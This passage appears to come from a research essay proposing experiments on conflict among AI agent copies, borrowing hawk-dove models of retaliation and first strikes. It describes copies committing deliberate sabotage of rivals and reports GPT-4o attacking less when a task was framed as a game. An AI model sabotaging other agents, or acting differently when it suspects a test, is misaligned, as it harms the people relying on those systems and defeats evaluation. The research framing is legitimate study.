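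Researchers could run such a test on Anthropic's server. They could prevent some copies from interfering with others, tell all the copies about this restriction, and record when each first committed deliberate sabotage. They would also need to give the copies a harmless way to settle the dispute from the start, so that ordinary work didn't look like an attack. Repeating the disputes with the same rivals would show whether a copy that had met resistance behaved differently the next time.

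The animal models also predict that, with V = 10 and C = 50, attacking a peaceful population should stop being worthwhile once more than one opponent in six retaliates, and should become worthwhile again if a first strike disables its target more than 83% of the time. Researchers could vary the retaliation rate and the first-strike success rate separately and see whether the frequency of attacks changes as predicted.

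In an experiment, defeat would have to matter to the agents, for instance by reducing a computing budget that they carried into later tasks. To test evolution as well as individual choice, researchers could copy agents in proportion to what they earned and watch whether retaliators spread, and whether doves drift in once attacks become rare. They would need several different models, because identical copies may keep the peace or fight only because they choose alike. They would also need to vary the wording and make the conflict look like ordinary work, since GPT-4o's attacks fell by four fifths when the instructions described the situation as a game.
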